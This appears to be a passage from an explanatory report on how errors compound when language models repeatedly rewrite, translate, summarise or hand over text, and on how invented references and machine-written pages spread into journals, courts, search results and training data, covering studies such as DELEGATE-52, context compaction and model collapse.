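| Document of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
| Main test, irrelevant files removed | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Main test, with irrelevant files | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Main test, with irrelevant files and tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |

Irrelevant files lowered the score by less than half a point after two edits but by more than six points after 20, so a short test would have missed most of the drop.

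Four GPT models all did worse when given basic tools for running code and handling files, scoring an average of six points lower after 20 edits. They read two to five times as much text as they did without tools. A program can change one line of a file without retyping the rest, but the models often rewrote files instead of changing them with code. GPT-5.4 used code alone for only 45% of its edits.

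The tools were simple, so this result is weak evidence about specialised editing software. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure whether users are satisfied or complete their tasks. The test also covers only edits that a model can reverse, and a poor edit that is easy to undo still gets a high score.

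Later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 appear to have no published scores. They probably do better, since the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions were only 16 months apart.

### A hundred translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. After each round, they compared the English text with the original using FActScore, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader.

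The texts lost facts slowly when translated through French and much faster through Thai. On news articles, Llama's factuality score fell 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral's fell more than five times as fast. The researchers suggest this is because the models were trained on less Thai. One news item changed as follows when Llama translated it through Thai.

| Round | Event | Meaning of "50,000" |
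|---|---|---|
| Original | Slabs fell off a lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car; the driver got a fine | value of the car, in pounds |
| 2 | A stone slab fell off the lorry and damaged a passing car | maximum value of the car, in pounds |
| 10 | A rock came off a bus and forced passing cars off the road | the bus's fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A rock struck a bus and caused an explosion | compensation for the bus, in dollars |
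| 100 | A rock hit a small car and caused an explosion | compensation for the car, in dollars |

The number survived all 100 rounds, although its meaning changed completely. A check that only looked for "50,000" would have found nothing wrong.

Texts lost facts faster in more complicated translation chains. The steepest decline occurred when each round took the text from English through French, Thai, Chinese and German and back to English, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each step. The factuality score fell to 5.4% after ten rounds, which means that about 75% of the facts survived each round on average. At that rate, essentially none would have survived 100 rounds, but the score was still 4%. The few remaining claims may have been too general to lose.

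Temperature and prompt wording both affected how many facts were lost. At a temperature of 1, Llama's score through French kept falling. With the temperature near zero, it slipped slightly in the first two rounds, then stayed stable. This makes sense because a model at near-zero temperature almost always gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back from a round trip unchanged, it will keep coming back unchanged. Llama also preserved more facts when the prompt told it not to add, omit or change any details than when the prompt only asked for a translation. These tests used only 30 articles, and the models in the study all had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the rates of loss may not apply to leading models.

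### Rephrasing and stable forms

Models also lose facts when they rephrase a text. When Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly reword news articles while preserving their full meaning, factuality fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues later found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) that a sentence passed repeatedly through a model may settle into a small recurring set of versions or keep turning into new ones. The result depends partly on the temperature setting and the original sentence.

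Fine details are more vulnerable than the overall picture. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time working from its previous version. Other software using the rephrased notes was about as good as before at predicting whether patients would return to hospital, but became progressively worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on small clinical details.

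Repeated rewriting can also make different texts more alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models. At each step, the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers looked for "attractors", values towards which texts drift from different starting points. For each property of the text, such as its length, they fitted a straight line:

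final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, each repetition of the chain brings the value closer to *I* / (1 − *s*), the position of the attractor. Suppose *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4, which puts the attractor at 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after one chain and 580 after two, while a text of 200 characters would grow to 380 and then 452.

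Perez and colleagues found attractors for every model, task and property they tested. These attractors were stronger when the instructions left more freedom, so continuing a text changed it more predictably than rephrasing it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and offensive texts quickly became inoffensive.

The study measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not factual accuracy. A text could become more polite without losing any facts. Length is the property most closely related to facts, since a text that keeps shrinking must eventually lose some details. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o mini to lengthen them. A text that has stopped changing may still be inaccurate, because a model can settle on a false version and reproduce it indefinitely.

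### Building on an earlier mistake

Errors can also persist within a single task. A model continues from its own earlier text, including any mistakes, and nothing in that text marks them as wrong. This may help explain why, in tests by Gekhman and colleagues, false facts in a model's reasoning often came before wrong answers.

DELEGATE-52 provides a more direct example. GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of the edits to check whether models had tried to follow the instructions. It classified about 8% of the edits in the lowest-scoring group as impossible because earlier errors had removed or spoiled the material required for them.

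Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how long a planted error would last. A small model with 1.5 billion weights passed a message containing 12 facts about a work project along a chain of six steps, seeing only the previous version each time. After the third step, Zeng replaced the name of one person in charge of something with a wrong one. The wrong name survived the remaining three steps in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format of the message. The other facts did not become noticeably less accurate.

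The model could not correct the name because nothing else in the message contradicted it. If the message had also included that person's email address, a model might have detected the conflict. Zeng did not test errors that other parts of the message contradict.

Without a planted error, a strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six steps in every format. The small model kept between 61% and 82%. Its losses show another way the formula can fail. When Zeng told the small model to use JSON, a format with labelled fields, it kept 80% of the facts after the first step and about 75% after six, whereas the formula would predict 26% after six. The model lost most of the missing facts when it converted prose into the labelled fields, and few when it copied the fields afterwards.

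Copying facts is easier than most work that models pass along. Zeng cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses occur when each stage transforms the content or the model is weak. Instructions may also matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that rumours in another study stayed accurate because the researchers told the models to pass them on "as accurately as possible". In Zeng's test, the strong model kept every fact in ordinary prose when told to copy names, numbers and codes exactly.

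### Summaries of summaries

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, often using tools. The history of a long task can exceed the model's maximum input length, so the software periodically has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model during that session. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the next summary is made from the previous one and whatever has happened since, so an omission carries over to every later summary.

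Exact numbers and exceptions are often the first details to be lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary stating that the cancer drug erlotinib is effective against several related proteins. The statement may be true, but it omits the measurements that show how strongly the drug acts on each one.

Summaries can also drop instructions. A user might tell an agent at the start never to email a client directly, but by the time the agent has a reason to send an email, it may have summarised its work several times and lost the instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced ConPACT, a test of such side constraints. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compaction methods kept only 17% of the constraints in that test on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved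 most of them.

The same paper suggests that rewriting the history does more harm than shortening it. In another experiment, software replaced old observations with placeholders and left the rest of the history unchanged. The agents solved as many programming tasks as agents that used summaries, at a lower cost. But this result supports the suggestion only indirectly, because the experiment measured how many tasks the agents solved, not whether constraints survived in the history.

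Losing details does not always hurt the final result. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models that accept inputs of a million tokens. Their success on long tasks hardly changed when the software summarised the history at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. No other method consistently beat having the agent write its own summary, even when the software also saved the complete history to a file. These results are compatible with ConPACT's, since an agent can complete a task without every detail from its history. But the agent may answer wrongly if someone later asks what a particular file contained.

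Stored memories can also become outdated. Some systems process documents in advance and reuse the result so that the model does not have to read them again. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that systems that did not rebuild this memory repeated outdated facts on most test items, even when the input contained the corrections. Corrections worked better when they named the question they answered, but the models accepted false corrections written this way almost as readily as true ones.

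### Notes from one agent to another

When several agents share a task, one may have to explain to the next what it has learned. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) studied this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one move in between.

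Liu compared a single agent that played eight games and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one game each. Each agent in the chain received a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor and wrote a new one based on that note and its own game. The rules of each game could fit in one note. An agent given the rules almost always won, while an agent without them almost always lost its first game.

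All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight games, the chain had only reached the level the single agent reached after about four. Depending on the model, the notes failed to pass on 19–48% of the benefit of remembering earlier games.

Liu then varied the chain to find the cause. New agents that received the complete record of earlier games did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another version, agents still played from a 300-character note, but each note's writer could read the record of every earlier game. At least for the stronger models, this recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%.

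Most of the loss therefore came from repeatedly summarising summaries. Some rules become clear only after several games, and by then an agent in the ordinary chain knows about the earlier games only from its predecessors' guesses. Telling the writers to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured list made little difference. A longer note helped, because it could include more of what the agents had seen.

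The agents in this experiment had to work out the rules themselves. Zeng's strong model lost very little over six steps, but its first message already contained every fact. Handing over an unfinished investigation is probably riskier than passing on a list of settled facts.

### Which checks stop the build-up?

The most reliable way to preserve facts is to write each summary from the original text. If each of ten successive summaries preserves 95% of the facts in the text before it, the tenth contains about 60% of the original facts, compared with 95% if the model writes every summary from the original.

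Agents must read more if they use the full history to write each note. In a chain of eight games, agents pass on seven notes, and the writers read 1 + 2 + … + 7, or 28, game records in total, compared with seven if each reads only the latest game. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* instead proposes checking each summary against its source. Software can also store exact figures and instructions separately and copy them unchanged, as in the remedy that preserved most of the constraints in ConPACT.

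When a document is edited repeatedly, a checker can catch more errors by comparing each version with the original than with the previous version. Suppose each edit corrupts 2% of a document's correct facts, and a checker repairs 80% of the errors it can detect. Without the checker, 33% of the facts would be wrong after 20 edits. If the checker compares each version only with the previous one, it can never detect an error that it missed the first time, and about 8% of the facts end up wrong. If it compares each version with the original, it can catch errors it missed earlier, and about 0.5% of the facts are wrong at any time. A real checker would do worse, because it might miss the same error repeatedly or treat a change the user wanted as an error.

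Microsoft also argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification, but its note gives no figures. Extra checks can also make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes adding a separate verifier, Jev, to agents that edited spreadsheets. Jev raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one task, Sol had correctly left some cells blank. Jev rejected the spreadsheet, and Sol then filled the cells with "Keep", which made the final answer wrong.

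When a verifier checks a strong model's answers, it has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could make wrong. If it fixed 20% of wrong answers and made 10% of correct ones wrong, it would raise GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by two percentage points but lower Sol's by more than six. At those rates, it would help only models that succeed less than two-thirds of the time.

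## What happens when model errors become source material?

When someone publishes a model's mistake, people and other models can treat it as a source. An invented reference might spread in four steps: a model invents it, a person publishes it, a search tool finds it, and a later model cites it. Researchers have documented each step, but mostly for different errors. The best-known phantom paper may have begun as a human mistake, and there is little evidence that invented references reach later models through training.

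### How often do models invent references?

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 test in which GPT-4o wrote six short literature reviews on mental health. The researchers looked up all 176 references and found that GPT-4o had invented 35 (19.9%), while another 64 referred to real works but contained an error, such as a wrong year. In total, 56% were invented or faulty, less than the "nearly two-thirds" given in the paper's abstract.

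GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have studied depression far more than the other two, so this fits the general finding that models do worse on facts that are rare in their training text. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only two reviews per disorder.

GPT-4o gave 33 of the invented references a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication online. Because 21 of these codes led to real but unrelated articles, a working link did not show that a reference was real.

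### Invented references in scientific papers

Authors can catch invented references before publication, so the rate in finished papers is much lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched publication databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search, for example because software misread the title, so the researchers measured the failure rate before chatbots became common and attributed only the increase above that rate to models. If 1.5% of references had failed in 2021 and 1.9% in 2025, they would have estimated that models invented 0.4% of the 2025 references.

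By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that authors cited 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied, assuming the trend up to August continued. The excess could have other causes, but it was larger in papers whose wording suggested that a model had helped write them.

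A Columbia University study in *The Lancet* found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the researchers audited papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is far higher, at 8,140 in August 2025 alone. The Columbia team counted individual references and filtered out likely false alarms, so it probably missed many, while the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include some real works. Both studies found rapid growth. In the Columbia data, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

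The number of hallucinated references found also depends on how they are defined. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors. It counted this reference as hallucinated, but Zhao and colleagues would not have, because they checked only titles. The audit confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

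Peer review removes few of these errors. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Experts in language models also miss them. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers appeared at the most recent conference.

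### Courts and consultancies

In a 2023 New York case, two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against the airline Avianca and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The case appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that courts missed. The count stood at 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

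The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, which projects to about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he considers the total small. The latest figures may rise as he finds more cases.

Courts are probably better than journals at stopping invented references, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case. But lawyers can now pick up an invented case without deliberately using a chatbot. According to a report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a British prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer shown during an internet search.

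Consultancy reports have no opposing party to challenge them. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that the consultancy's publication was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, warned that invented citations were becoming more common.

### A phantom paper

In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, noticed that an author had cited a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication", as his. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) says he searched for the title and found it again with a different year, a different journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. He had worked with Piattoeva, but they had not written that paper either.

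Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, helps such references spread. When it finds a reference in a paper's bibliography but can't find the work, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]". This is useful for real works that are not online, but it also gives phantom papers an entry and a citation count. Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the phantom paper by Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations on Google Scholar.

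Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It confidently answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from another journal, which had only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it.

Repeated citation can also hide phantom papers from auditors. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a phantom paper with 43 citations could have passed their check. They also found that a growing share of references matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as citations in other papers.

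It is unclear whether a model invented this paper. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although Tay warns that they come from poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong. People can also spread a phantom paper without models. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a nonexistent article that had collected nearly 400 citations. Kroonenberg had first noticed it in a journal's guidelines for authors.

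A later study examined 137 papers that cited versions of the phantom Williamson paper, and also had a model write ten essays on the subject. The model invented 9.2% of the essays' references, including one that exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson paper. The model may have copied that reference, but it could also have invented it again. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* explains that such references combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways.

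Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references from papers in the training data, but they did not test this. Tay thinks invented references are too rare in training text to have much influence, and knows of no study that has tested whether they do.

Specialised research tools can prevent most invented references by not letting the model write references itself. In a method Tay describes, software gives each retrieved passage a unique code, and the model cites only the code. A separate program checks that the code exists and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model can still cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support.

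### A made-up disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how false information spreads by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. She mentioned it in blogs and posted preprints by an invented author at a nonexistent university. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one stated that the entire paper was made up.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot repeated false information about bixonimania anyway, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström tells Feltman that a chatbot suggested the disease only after she had described the symptoms, ruled out more common conditions and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

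*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but she gives no measurements from before and after. It is also unclear whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or found it by searching. Because a person rather than a model invented the disease, the experiment shows only how a false claim can spread once it is online.

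### Machine-written pages in search results

Models also write whole web pages that other models then retrieve. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulated this with 1,000 questions and ten real web pages for each. A small model, GPT-5-nano, combined these pages into new articles designed to rank well in searches. The researchers added the articles one at a time, up to 20 per question, and had a model answer each question from the top ten results.

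| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, keyword search | Share of top ten, ranked by a model | Correct answers, keyword / model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% / 70% |

Machine-written pages were overrepresented in the top results, but the answers did not get worse, partly because 67% of the new pages contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the originals. A problem that is harder to notice is that agreement between pages becomes weaker evidence. If one original page gives a wrong date and five machine-written articles repeat it, a reader finds six pages that agree, but all six rely on the same source.

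The researchers repeated the test with machine-written pages that contained deliberate errors. When these made up two-thirds of all pages, they filled 19% of the top ten places in keyword search but less than 0.1% when a model ranked the results. The answering model rarely cited them, and accuracy with keyword search fell only from 68% to 66%. These pages were not based on the originals, so the test provides little evidence about good articles with one wrong detail.

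Yu and colleagues designed their pages to rank well, but vector search can also favour ordinary machine-written text over human text with a similar meaning. This preference seems to come from training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), an early version of one search model strongly favoured machine-written text on one dataset and human-written text on another. After further training on examples of relevant passages, it favoured machine-written text on both. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that such training teaches search models to rely on superficial features that relevant passages share with machine-written text.

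The answering model may favour its own writing too. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, giving it the same web pages each time. They turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it and asked again. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. xQc had gone from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, no longer appeared.

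In 79.6% of 1,528 such simulations, the model came to give essentially the same answer every time. This happened only when the researchers added articles written by the model. They left out questions with a single correct answer, because agreement on those is desirable. Their results therefore show how less common items can disappear from answers, but not whether a false date would displace a true one.

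### Model collapse

Language models can degrade when developers train each new model on text written by the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that such models first lose rare content and eventually produce text that bears little resemblance to the original data. They called this "model collapse". In their best-known example, a small language model in the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

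That kind of nonsense is easy to notice. For people who look up facts, the earlier loss of rare content matters more, and it can happen even if every model learns its training text perfectly. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements, one of which gives the birthplace of an obscure poet. A perfect model gives that statement a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the model writes 1,000 statements to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the birthplace is

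(1 − 1/1,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

If the birthplace is missing, no later model in the chain can recover it. If it does appear, it could be lost in the next generation with a similar probability. The table gives approximate chances that a fact has disappeared.

| Times the original text states the fact | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
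| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A model may lose a specific fact, such as a poet's birthplace, but retain the general pattern that poets have birthplaces, so it may invent one when asked. Facts that appear only once in the training text are at greatest risk of being lost, and models already tend to get them wrong.

### Keeping the original text

In the example, each model learns only from the last one's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text usually adds to old text instead of replacing it. They analysed a simple case, fitting a line or its equivalent in more dimensions to noisy data. If the first generation has an average error of *E* and each generation's data replace the last, the error after *n* generations is

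*n* × *E*.

If every generation also keeps all the earlier data, the error is at most

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*,

which never exceeds about 1.64 × *E*. After ten generations, the error is 10 × *E* with replacement but at most 1.55 × *E* with accumulation. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

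Keeping the original text also protects the poet's birthplace. After ten generations, at least one of the collection's 11,000 statements still gives the birthplace. There is about a 5% chance that no model repeated it, in which case its share has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11,000. A real model with limited memory might then fail to learn it, even though it is still in the training text.

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple statistical model that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, adding more of the same mixture eventually stops reducing errors. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of the term and argued that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions,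 such as discarding all earlier data.

Developers can keep text from before chatbots existed, but it contains nothing about later events. For those, they depend on the web, where models now write about as many new articles as people do, according to research that Druck and Smith cite. Tests of average quality may not reveal which facts a model has forgotten. For example, if a poet's birthplace makes up 0.1% of the original text, a model could forget it and still predict the other 99.9% equally well.
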